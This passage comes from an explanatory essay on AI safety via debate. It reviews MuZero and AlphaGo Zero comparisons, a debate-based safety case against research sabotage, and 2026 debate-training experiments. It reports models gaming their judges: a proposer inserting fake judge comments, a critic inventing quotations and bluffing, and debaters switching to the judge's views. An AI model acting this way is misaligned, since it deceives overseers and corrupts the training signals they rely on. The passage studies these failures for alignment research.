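The loss varies a lot even among tasks of this sort. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its actions instead of relying on given rules. The researchers switched its search on and off at different stages across eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and Go on a small 9-by-9 board. The scores below are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

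| Where the program uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with only one step of lookahead for the training targets | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these during training | 90.3% |
| Both during training, and when playing afterwards | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy had therefore gained most of the benefit of search, and searching during play added little in most tasks. The exceptions were small-board Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Stopping after the opening answers assumes that debate is more like the majority of these tasks than like Go, the game that inspired the comparison.

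The results in the table are less encouraging for how debaters train, because the policy that scored 90.3% learned from full search, and debaters usually have no search to learn from. The program with one step of lookahead is a closer but inexact match, and it reached about half that score.

Hamrick and colleagues also found that adding search after training can hurt performance, which collapsed when they replaced MuZero's usual search with one that examined all moves equally. They suspect the value estimates were poor for moves the policy rarely makes, because the program had little experience of them. Debates about unusual answers could have a similar problem, because the critic would have had little practice refuting them.

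### Measuring the gap in debate

The *amortization gap* is how much better the answer chosen by running the search or debates is than the answer the trained model gives at once. For questions with checkable answers, and with $y(a)$ again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[y(a_{\text{debate}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[y(a_{\text{open}})\big]$$

where $a_{\text{open}}$ is the model's first answer and $a_{\text{debate}}$ is the one that a set of debates selects. The second term is the proposal accuracy. A researcher could measure the gap as follows:

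1. Freeze the model after debate training and take questions that it hasn't seen.
2. Record one opening answer to each question and check whether it is correct.
3. Draw, say, ten opening answers to the same question, debate each one many times, and keep the answer with the best average verdict.
4. Check that answer too, and subtract the first accuracy from the second.

The result depends on the number of answers and the number of debates, so a gap means little unless the researcher reports both numbers. A fair test would also include a comparison like Arcadia Alignment's, in which the model uses the same amount of computation to think longer instead of debating.

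Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment measured a gap of this kind, but for a model that had not been trained by debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a model by debate but scored only Alice's first solution. Running a selection experiment before and after debate training would show how much of the initial gap the training had closed.

A small gap in accuracy between the opening answers and the answers selected by debate wouldn't be enough to show that training succeeded. Suppose the opening answers are right 50% of the time before training and the selected answers are right 65% of the time. If both figures are around 65% after training, the opening answers have gained the accuracy that debate used to add. If both are around 50%, the gap is just as small, but only because debate no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

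The gap can also be negative. Suppose that, in the toy tree, the model opens with R 80% of the time, and the researcher draws ten answers and holds enough debates to estimate their values accurately. If the critic finds its best reply 90% of the time, the debates will almost always select R, and the gap is +20 percentage points. If the critic finds that reply only 10% of the time, the debates select W whenever it appears among the ten answers. Only 11% of sets of ten contain no W, so accuracy drops from 80% to 11% and the gap is −69 points.

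It therefore makes sense to measure the same gap in verdicts by replacing $y(a)$ with $V(a)$. In this example, selection always raises the expected verdict. If the verdicts improve but accuracy doesn't, the debates are leading to answers that the judge overrates.

### What a safety case asks for after training

Seven years after the original proposal, Irving and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute described what a developer would need to show before relying on a debate-trained model, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025). A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper considers a somewhat superhuman system that does AI research inside a company and might try to sabotage that research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline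 data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre.

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while people use the system.
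4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim is a demanding version of the idea that an opening answer can stand in for the whole debate tree. Buhl and colleagues define a hypothetical process, $M$, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess every path. Running $M$ would take far too much computation. The developer has to argue that the trained system gives the same answers as a slightly perturbed version of $M$ would, and that those answers are mostly true.

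The behaviour of a system that meets this standard could still drift on new kinds of questions, or the system might have behaved well in training only to avoid correction. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a debate about every answer and action during use, with the same rewards as before, and the developer retrains the system on the results every $k$ steps. For most answers and actions, the debates are used to correct later behaviour. The test for the research paper is stricter. The developer trains a version of the model to check the paper, holds $n$ debates about it, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them.

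Repeating the debates helps only against some kinds of error. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, it has a 0.03% chance of passing all five, but if it relies on a mistake that the judge always makes, it passes every time. Requiring five passes also rejects more good papers, since one that passes each debate 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of passing all five.

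Continued training also takes time to correct mistakes, so the setting must be what Buhl and colleagues call low-stakes. If a single decision can do at most $\rho$ damage and retraining happens every $k$ decisions, the damage between retrainings is at most $\rho k$, which must be small compared with everything at stake. Even if it rarely errs, a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action doesn't meet this condition.

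To support the first claim, the developer needs evidence that neither debater has missed a much better strategy. Buhl and colleagues call this an exploration guarantee and admit that nobody knows how to obtain a reliable one. One of their suggestions is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls. The toy tree shows why this could work. If Bob's chance of finding the best reply rises from 10% to 90%, Alice's expected verdict falls from 0.84 to 0.36 when she opens with W, but only from 0.79 to 0.71 when she opens with R. A large drop would suggest that her opening had depended on a weak critic. A small drop would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since Bob might still have failed to find the objection.

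Buhl and colleagues say their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment pay too little attention to the whole life of a system, in contrast to established practice in other safety-critical industries. The debate sketch does better than most on this point because its argument includes continued training and checking.

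For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the system could propose many candidate actions and debate them before taking one, but they aren't confident that this would be enough. Debating before acting, much as AlphaGo Zero searches before every move, would also require the extra computation that Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018 to avoid.

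## What happens to opening answers after debate training?

In 2026 two groups trained language models on judged debates and then checked whether the models' opening answers had become more accurate. Both used mathematics problems with known answers. The debate rewards came only from the judge, so the researchers could use the known answers to check whether debaters who won more were also right more often.

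### Debate compared with a judge alone

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems, half for training and half for validation, resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

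The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique first. The third was *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where an automatic answer check determines the reward. Debate is meant for tasks that have no such check, so RLVR served as a rough upper limit. The table gives the peak accuracy of Alice's solutions on the validation problems.

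| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and RLVR:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. On a task without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training at that point, so a method that holds its accuracy is worth more than the two-point difference suggests.

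They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. If $p$ is the share of solutions that are correct, $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share that are both correct and accepted, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of them regardless of content is right 72.5% of the time but has an MCC of 0. The MCC declined steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer in debate.

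The transcripts suggest why. In the baseline, where Bob didn't play, Alice learned to insert comments into her solutions in the voice of the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. She also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice didn't learn to impersonate the judge or Bob, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

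Two remedies that required fewer resources failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly when she had to write short numbered steps.

### How certain is the two-point gain?

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats every attempt as independent, but attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In a hypothetical case with eight attempts per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the effective sample would be 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 times smaller, the margin of error about twice as wide, and the probability about 92%.

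The comparison also pools four debate runs that differed in Bob's word limit or prompt, while the three baseline runs differed only in their random seed. The 45% figure is even less certain because it depends on a single RLVR run. If a different RLVR run had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%.

The gap between rewards on training and validation problems was much larger for RLVR than for either method with a judge. The researchers suspect that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, so the smaller gap may not be an advantage of using a judge. With only a fifth of the training data, RLVR and the judge-alone baseline both generalised worse, and the decline was greater for RLVR.

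### A weaker judge, and a debater told to be wrong

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. It could no longer work out most problems, so it had to rely more on the debate. Without a critic, Alice quickly exploited it. Adding Bob's critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from Alice helped further. With the rebuttal, the accuracy of her opening solutions nearly matched what debate had achieved with the normal judge. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

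The arguments were poor. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. In her rebuttals, Alice wrote in capitals and accused Bob of misconduct. Kenton and colleagues tentatively regard the result as good for debate, though they had hoped for different arguments.

In another test, the prompt told Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, and sometimes she even mentioned the instruction in her solution. But because wrong answers lost, she learned to ignore the instruction. Her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as with a normal prompt, with or without Bob, so the recovery doesn't depend on debate. The judge's verdicts again stayed more accurate with debate.

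The researchers call this a mild test. Prompted behavior is easy to unlearn, but a habit of deceiving from earlier training might be harder to correct.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Wells and colleagues used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, as the debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In one version of the debate, the critic replied once to the proposal. In a longer version, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic gave a final response.

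Proposal accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run, most with RLVR and least with the judge alone, with the two debate versions in between. When the Qwen model was the judge, the four methods gave about the same accuracy. That judge could distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly from the start, so a critic could improve its judgments only slightly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports that debate helped in only some cases, in tests without any training. Debate raised the judge's score (macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally) by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two.

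The judge's verdicts got worse even as the proposals improved. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every proposal harshly, whether or not it contained a mistake. It also learned to call the proposal correct in its first critique and then condemn it in its final response, when the proposer could no longer reply.

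Wells and colleagues present these runs as an illustration rather than a comparison of methods. They used one random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

Proposals can improve even while verdicts get worse, because the proposer learns from differences in reward between its attempts at the same problem, not from the rewards themselves. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic has learned to pressure it into rejecting proposals, the judge accepts only 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of proposals are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 81% to about 43%, but a correct proposal is still 15 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one.

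Wells and colleagues ran eight debates per problem and subtracted the average reward from each debate's reward, which removes any drop common to all eight. The covariance between verdicts and correctness can therefore stay positive even if most verdicts are wrong. A smaller covariance makes learning slower and noisier, and if the judge rejected everything, there would be nothing to learn from. If the critic's attacks worked better on correct solutions than on wrong ones, training would make the proposals worse.

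### Why the two experiments found different problems

Debate protected the judge in one experiment, but in the other the judge got worse during debate training. The two set-ups differed in several ways.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight votes | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length limits | 50 to 150 words for critiques, none for private reasoning | 768 tokens for each piece of text, including private reasoning |
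| Who speaks last | Bob, or Alice if there is a rebuttal | The critic |

The word limit probably accounts for much of the difference, because Kenton and colleagues saw the same failure without it. In their preliminary runs, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to side with longer arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to their announcement of the results. They now expect a critic to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts the critic.

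The order of turns probably matters too. Wells and colleagues blame part of the problem on the critic having the last word. That can't be the whole explanation, since Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs. But with the weakened judge, giving Alice an extra turn made the verdicts more reliable. A weak judge may need someone to answer a bluff that a strong judge could discount by itself.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise a third difference, which is how much the debaters had left to learn. The Qwen model had already mastered most of MATH, and they suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Both conditions could encourage a critic to bluff. If nine in ten proposals are correct, a critic that wins only when it finds a real mistake gets at most a tenth of the available reward. It can get more only by having correct solutions rejected. In the DeepMind runs,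 about a third of Alice's solutions were wrong at the start and a quarter at the end, so honest criticism was better rewarded. A critic limited to 768 tokens of reasoning may also find it easier to sound certain than to check a long calculation.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is a guess. The length of training may also matter. Wells and colleagues budgeted for runs of about 100 steps, and even their baseline never reached the stage where accuracy falls, so their results can't show whether debate would have prevented the fall or whether the critic's behaviour would eventually have harmed the proposer's performance.

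### Do bad critiques matter if users see only the opening answer?

Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only Alice's first response when they deploy a model, so they say they mostly don't care what Bob does, as long as Alice's response is correct and aligned. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who should make the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob may even lie, since his attack is meant to make Alice produce a solution that can survive it. Wells and colleagues likewise suggest that dishonest critiques may be acceptable if proposal quality is the only goal.

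The best evidence for this view comes from the weakened judge. In one run, the prompts told Alice to answer wrongly and Bob to mislead the judge. Alice stopped following her instruction, but Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing him. Alice's peak accuracy was still about the same as with ordinary prompts. An honest prompt had equally little effect on Bob. The default prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned nothing for doing so and had almost stopped conceding by late in training.

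Yet both groups are uneasy about their critics. Kenton and colleagues note that limiting Bob's words may also stop him from explaining a subtle error, so Alice could get away with it. The collapse in the runs without a word limit shows that a critic's behaviour can also ruin the opening answers. If the bluffing lowers the scores of right and wrong solutions equally, Alice still learns to be right, but if it works best against, say, unusual but valid methods, she learns to avoid them.

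Using one model for both parts creates another problem. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards because a model rewarded for circumventing its user's intentions might become generally more willing to do so. That worry should also apply to Bob, who is rewarded for fabricating quotations and has the same weights as Alice, who goes on to answer users' questions. Even if a developer discards Bob's critiques, the model keeps what it learned by writing them. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on traits such as deception to future work, and measuring the accuracy of mathematics answers wouldn't reveal them.

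Critique quality also matters for debates held after training, where a critic that condemns everything would be useless. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running a full debate on a deployed model to catch bad behaviour, and the safety case in the previous section requires debates throughout deployment.

One remedy would be to stop paying critics for winning. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained small models as generators, which solve a problem, and critics, which read the solutions and write an answer of their own. A critic is rewarded for being right when the generators are wrong. Leaving out a small bonus for brevity, its training signal is

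$$A = 2\,(R - \text{acc}_G)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if not, and $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of generators that were correct. If all the generators were wrong, a correct critic gets +2. If all of them were right, it gets 0 for agreeing and −2 for talking itself into a wrong answer. Such a critic has no reason to attack a correct solution. The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%, and Pulici and colleagues trace the gain to critics correcting the generators' errors. But it needs an answer check to calculate $R$, and it keeps the critics in use after training.

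Wells and colleagues propose changes that don't require checking the answer, such as penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a false objection, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would end the exploitation or just lead the critic to find subtler tricks.

### Training on agreement instead of verdicts

Researchers also use "debate" for a cooperative procedure in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. No copy has to win, and there is no judge. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), three copies answered each problem, revised once, and then took a majority vote. The model was then trained, without using the correct answers, to prefer revised solutions that reached the majority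 answer over those that didn't.

Opening answers improved substantially. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the pairwise method described earlier, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering alone rose from 22.9% to 46.0% on MATH and from 57.9% to 77.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on the majority's answers worked about as well as training on the correct ones.

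The experiments limited each answer to 256 tokens, however, and the untrained models often reached the limit before finishing. Samanta and colleagues attribute at least 69% of the gains they analysed to better reasoning and the rest to finishing within the limit. But a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that gained 15 points on MATH with the limit gained only 6 when it could write up to 2,048 tokens, though its gain on GSM8K remained around 25 points. The researchers suggest that training on short answers and testing on long ones reduced the improvement.

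Agreement differs from a judge's verdict because it comes from the model being trained. In judged debate, a proposer can win with a wrong answer by exploiting a weakness of the judge. Cooperative debate has no judge to exploit, but a mistake that most copies make becomes the training target. One of the paper's examples asks how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to go 100 miles. One copy correctly answered 300 miles, but two answered 48, so 48 won the vote. In a judged debate, a critic would have been rewarded for pointing out that the car had already gone 100 miles on a third of a tank.

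Voting works when correct answers attract more votes than any particular mistake. If there are only two possible answers and each copy is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, but that falls to 35% if each copy is right only 40% of the time. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, and mistakes scattered among them rarely win a vote. Across 742 problems, majority responses were correct 68.0% of the time and minority responses 28.1%. On questions where models share a misconception, training on agreement would make them more consistently wrong.

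### The direct answer against the debated answer

Experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues show that debate training can improve opening answers. They don't measure the amortization gap, because neither group compared its trained model's immediate answer with the one the model would choose by debating several candidates.

Samanta and colleagues do report both kinds of accuracy for cooperative debate, so we can calculate the gap between them. The table shows their results for DPO training, with gaps in percentage points.

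| Model | Problems | Alone, before → after | In debate, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | MATH | 7.7% → 23.5% | 32.4% → 42.6% | 24.7 → 19.1 |
| Qwen 2B | GSM8K | 23.0% → 43.9% | 49.6% → 58.5% | 26.6 → 14.6 |
| Qwen 2B | MathQA | 5.0% → 20.9% | 24.2% → 28.3% | 19.2 → 7.4 |
| Llama 8B | MATH | 22.9% → 46.0% | 32.8% → 59.7% | 9.9 → 13.7 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 57.9% → 77.4% | 74.0% → 81.9% | 16.1 → 4.6 |
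| Llama 8B | MathQA | 29.7% → 51.2% | 44.6% → 69.3% | 14.9 → 18.1 |

In every row, the trained model answering alone did better than before training but still worse than three copies of itself in debate. Across the four models and three problem sets, this gap narrowed in six cases and widened in six. It narrowed for every model on GSM8K, the easiest set. So opening answers can improve a lot without catching up with debate, because the debates improve too. AlphaGo Zero's training had a similar effect, since a better network also made the search stronger.

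Some of the gap comes from voting rather than discussion, since three copies writing two answers each produce six responses, while one copy answering once produces one. A separate run with the Llama 8B model on MATH shows both effects. Before training, reading the other answers didn't help. Average accuracy went from 22.9% to 22.5%, and the vote then raised it to 32.8%. After one round of training, discussion raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 55.7%, and the vote added only 2.5 points. The model had learned to make better use of the other copies' answers, but a user who asks for a single answer doesn't get that benefit.

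Training data can affect how much of the improvement reaches the opening answer. Samanta and colleagues normally include the other copies' answers in the prompt during training. When they left those out, the Llama 8B model did better alone on MATH (49.9% instead of 46.4%) and worse in debate (57.2% instead of 60.8%), which roughly halved the gap between the two. In five of eight comparisons, however, including the other answers also improved the model's performance alone.

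Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, tried to transfer the benefits of debate to a single answer. They recorded cooperative debates between five copies of a model, kept the lines of reasoning that led to the correct answer, and trained a single model on them. Their methods included imitating the reasoning and reinforcement learning with a model that scores each step. The trained models did 4.8% better overall than a single model without this training and "only slightly worse" than a full debate. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero's policy learns from its search, except that Luo and colleagues used known answers to decide which reasoning to keep, and the model that learned from the debates was often much smaller than the one that had held them. The remaining difference in accuracy between the trained model and the full debate therefore reflects both what was lost in the transfer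 and the smaller model's limits.

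## What changes when a judge replaces the rules of the game?

The rules of Go define winning, so a program that wins more often is a better player by definition. In debate, the judge's verdict is only a proxy for the truth. A debater that starts winning more often may have learned to give better answers or to exploit the judge's mistakes, and you can't tell which from the win rate alone. Kovařík and Carey treat a Go match as a debate in which each move argues for the player's strategy. The more convincing side is always right, because anyone can count the score. But a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer when the question is which restaurant to visit or which of two immigration policies is better for society.

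### How the judge's mistakes spread

The judge scores only the leaves of the game tree, but a mistaken score can affect value estimates, search and training. $V(s)$ is an average of verdicts, a minimax value comes from comparing verdicts, and each training update favours statements that led to better verdicts.

Some mistakes are harmless. If a judge scores every finished debate 0.1 too high, every minimax value is also 0.1 too high and the best opening doesn't change. Small errors are harmless too. Let $J^*(T)$ be the score that a judge who never erred would give a finished debate $T$. Taking a maximum or a minimum can't enlarge the biggest error among the scores, so

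$$|J(T) - J^*(T)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |V_J - V_{J^*}| \le \varepsilon$$

where $V_J$ and $V_{J^*}$ are the minimax values of the same opening under the two judges. If the right answer deserves 0.8 and the best wrong answer deserves 0.4, errors smaller than 0.2 can't reverse their order, however long the debate is.

The condition has to hold for every debate, though, and a judge whose errors are small on average may still make a few very large ones.

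AlphaGo Zero's value estimate $v$ also makes large errors, but the program can correct them by searching deeper, to positions where the consequences of a mistake are visible, and by retraining $v$ on the results of finished games. A search of Go's whole game tree would make no errors because it wouldn't need estimates. If debaters could search their whole game tree, the proposer would find the opening that does best with this judge, even if it does best because of the judge's mistakes.

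### Why more search can favour a wrong answer

Suppose a judge scores right answers 0.8 and most wrong answers 0.3, but 2% of the ways of writing up a wrong answer hit a blind spot and score 0.95. If you tested this judge on a right answer and a randomly chosen write-up of a wrong one, it would prefer the right answer 98% of the time.

Now let a proposer compare the right answer with $n$ versions of wrong answers and keep whichever scores highest. It ends up with a wrong answer with probability

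$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 2% for one version, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. The judge is the same in each case. The proposer has just searched harder, and the search finds the rare errors that a random test would mostly miss.

A critic can undo much of this damage. If it exposes nine in ten of these blind spots and brings the score back to 0.3, only 0.2% of the wrong versions still fool the judge. A proposer that tries a hundred wrong versions then has an 18% chance of fooling the judge at least once, down from 87%.

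But the critic can search for the judge's blind spots too. If each false objection has a 2% chance of turning the judge against a right answer, a critic that can choose from a hundred of them will defeat the right answer 87% of the time. Adding a critic therefore helps only if true objections persuade the judge more reliably than false ones.

Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Every path after the right answer would then end in a low score, so a better search wouldn't help Bob.

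### Turning up the players' strength

A 2026 experiment tested how search interacts with a flawed judge by extending the 2018 digit game to photographs and pictures of clothing. The judge, a small neural network, saw only 4 of an image's 36 cells. In the debate version, one player named what the image showed, then took turns with a critic choosing cells to reveal. In consultancy, a single player named what the image showed and chose all 4 cells.

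The experimenters could adjust the players' strength. At full strength, a player searched the full tree of choices and took the best move. Weaker players picked at random from their top few moves. The weakest player revealed cells at random and named the class that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

The judge had trained only on randomly chosen cells and did not train further during the game. The table shows how often the first player named the correct class. The "whitened" images are altered so that simple statistics no longer distinguish the classes.

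| Images | Random evidence | Consultancy at full strength | Debate at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

When the consultant had no opponent, stronger play lowered accuracy on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 percentage points. The consultant looked for the four cells that would make the judge most confident in any class, and that class was often wrong. Adding the critic prevented most of this loss in accuracy.

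Debate hardly improved on random evidence. With equally strong players, the gain was never more than 2.9 points, even at the best strength setting. The experimenters concluded that the critic had mainly kept the first player away from misleading evidence, not helped the judge solve harder problems. Random evidence is also unusually good in this game because averaging over thousands of random glimpses of a picture mostly favours the truth, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

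The experimenters then trained the judge on the evidence that players chose and showed it which class they had named. Debate's advantage disappeared. On ordinary digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and debates in which each player revealed two cells at once reached 93 to 94%. On whitened clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 75 to 76%. The judge had learned mostly to believe the first player, while still penalising claims that the visible cells showed to be false. Longer debates did worse, and the experimenters couldn't clearly explain why.

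So a judge that has practised against strong players may not need a critic, at least in a game this simple. But its training used the correct labels. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed in 2018 because training it alongside the players would assume that someone knows the truth, and debate is for questions where nobody does. A developer could train a judge on questions with known answers and hope that its skill carries over to the rest. The rules of Go need no training and stay equally reliable however strong the players become.

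### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Human judges bring their own opinions to a debate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. These errors are worse for training than random ones because they don't cancel out over many debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief. It used 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

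Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate therefore corrected some mistaken judges, but 57.6% is still a weak training signal, because guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers gave AI judges true or false beliefs in the prompt. Debate tended to reinforce whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with false beliefs, rising from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still wrong about four times out of five. A prompted belief may not behave like one acquired in training. Small judges could lose accuracy even without a prompted belief. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates.

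A debater that trains against a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 would be rewarded for agreeing with the judge, whether or not the judge is right. A stronger opponent would change this only if it could find an argument that the judge accepts.

### Debaters argue better for what they believe

A model's own opinions seem to affect how well it argues in a debate, whereas a Go program plays black or white without any belief about which side is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models 300 moral and other contentious questions. They ran each question five times and counted the most common answer as the model's belief. They then discarded questions on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145.

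The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This would help debate if models' beliefs are usually true, because the honest side would have an advantage even without refuting the other side. When a model believes a wrong answer, that answer gets the advantage. These models had not been trained to debate, and a model rewarded for winning on either side might become equally persuasive on both.

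In a less encouraging experiment, the researchers told a model before some debates that the judge was a person whose outlook conflicted with the model's own belief, then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. In debate training, the side a model chooses is its opening answer, so if the judge's views are predictable, the easiest way to win may be to open with them. A Go program can't win this way because the rules decide the winner.

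Persuasive arguments weren't necessarily the best-written ones. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those a model made against its own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. But the debate judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs largely decided the result.

### Who speaks last

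Go favours the player who moves first, while debate often favours the one who speaks last. When the models in the study by Carro and colleagues took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing.

Part of this advantage is mathematical. For any function $\varphi(x,y)$,

$$\max_x \min_y \varphi(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x \varphi(x,y)$$

A player who wants a high value does at least as well moving second as moving first, because seeing the other player's choice can't hurt. Kovařík and Carey use this to connect the order of play with the accuracy of a debate. In their model, a judge hears facts about the world and ends with a belief between 0 and 1. If the belief under best play would be 0.4 with one order and 0.7 with the other, any answer between 0.4 and 0.7 is an optimal opening, so the worst-case error is at least 0.15, half of the gap.

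The order of speaking can move the judge's verdict from one end of the scale to the other. For example, the answer to a question might flip each time someone reveals a certain kind of fact, while the judge always thinks that the latest such fact is probably the last. The judge then confidently changes sides after every statement, so the last speaker wins. But the order makes no difference if the judge adds up arguments that are separate pieces of evidence, such as the pros and cons of a car.

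Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2018:

- **Simultaneous turns.** Both debaters write each statement without seeing what the other is writing. This removes the asymmetry but may make the game noisier or harder to learn.
- **Paired games.** The debaters play twice and swap places, and the judge decides who did better overall. The judge has twice as much to read.
- **A points handicap.** Go gives the second player extra points, known as *komi*, to make up for moving second. The 2018 paper gives the figure as 6.5. A debate would need a judge who can give a graded score.

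Simultaneous turns are now common in experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used them to avoid favouring the second speaker, and swapped the order in which judges saw the arguments.

A handicap would do little in training that already uses graded scores, because it would raise the scores of Alice's good and bad answers equally. In Go, extra points matter because they can turn a narrow loss into a win. The advantage of speaking last, like a critic's bluffing, distorts Alice's opening only if it works better against some answers than others.

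### Playing to win and playing for an answer

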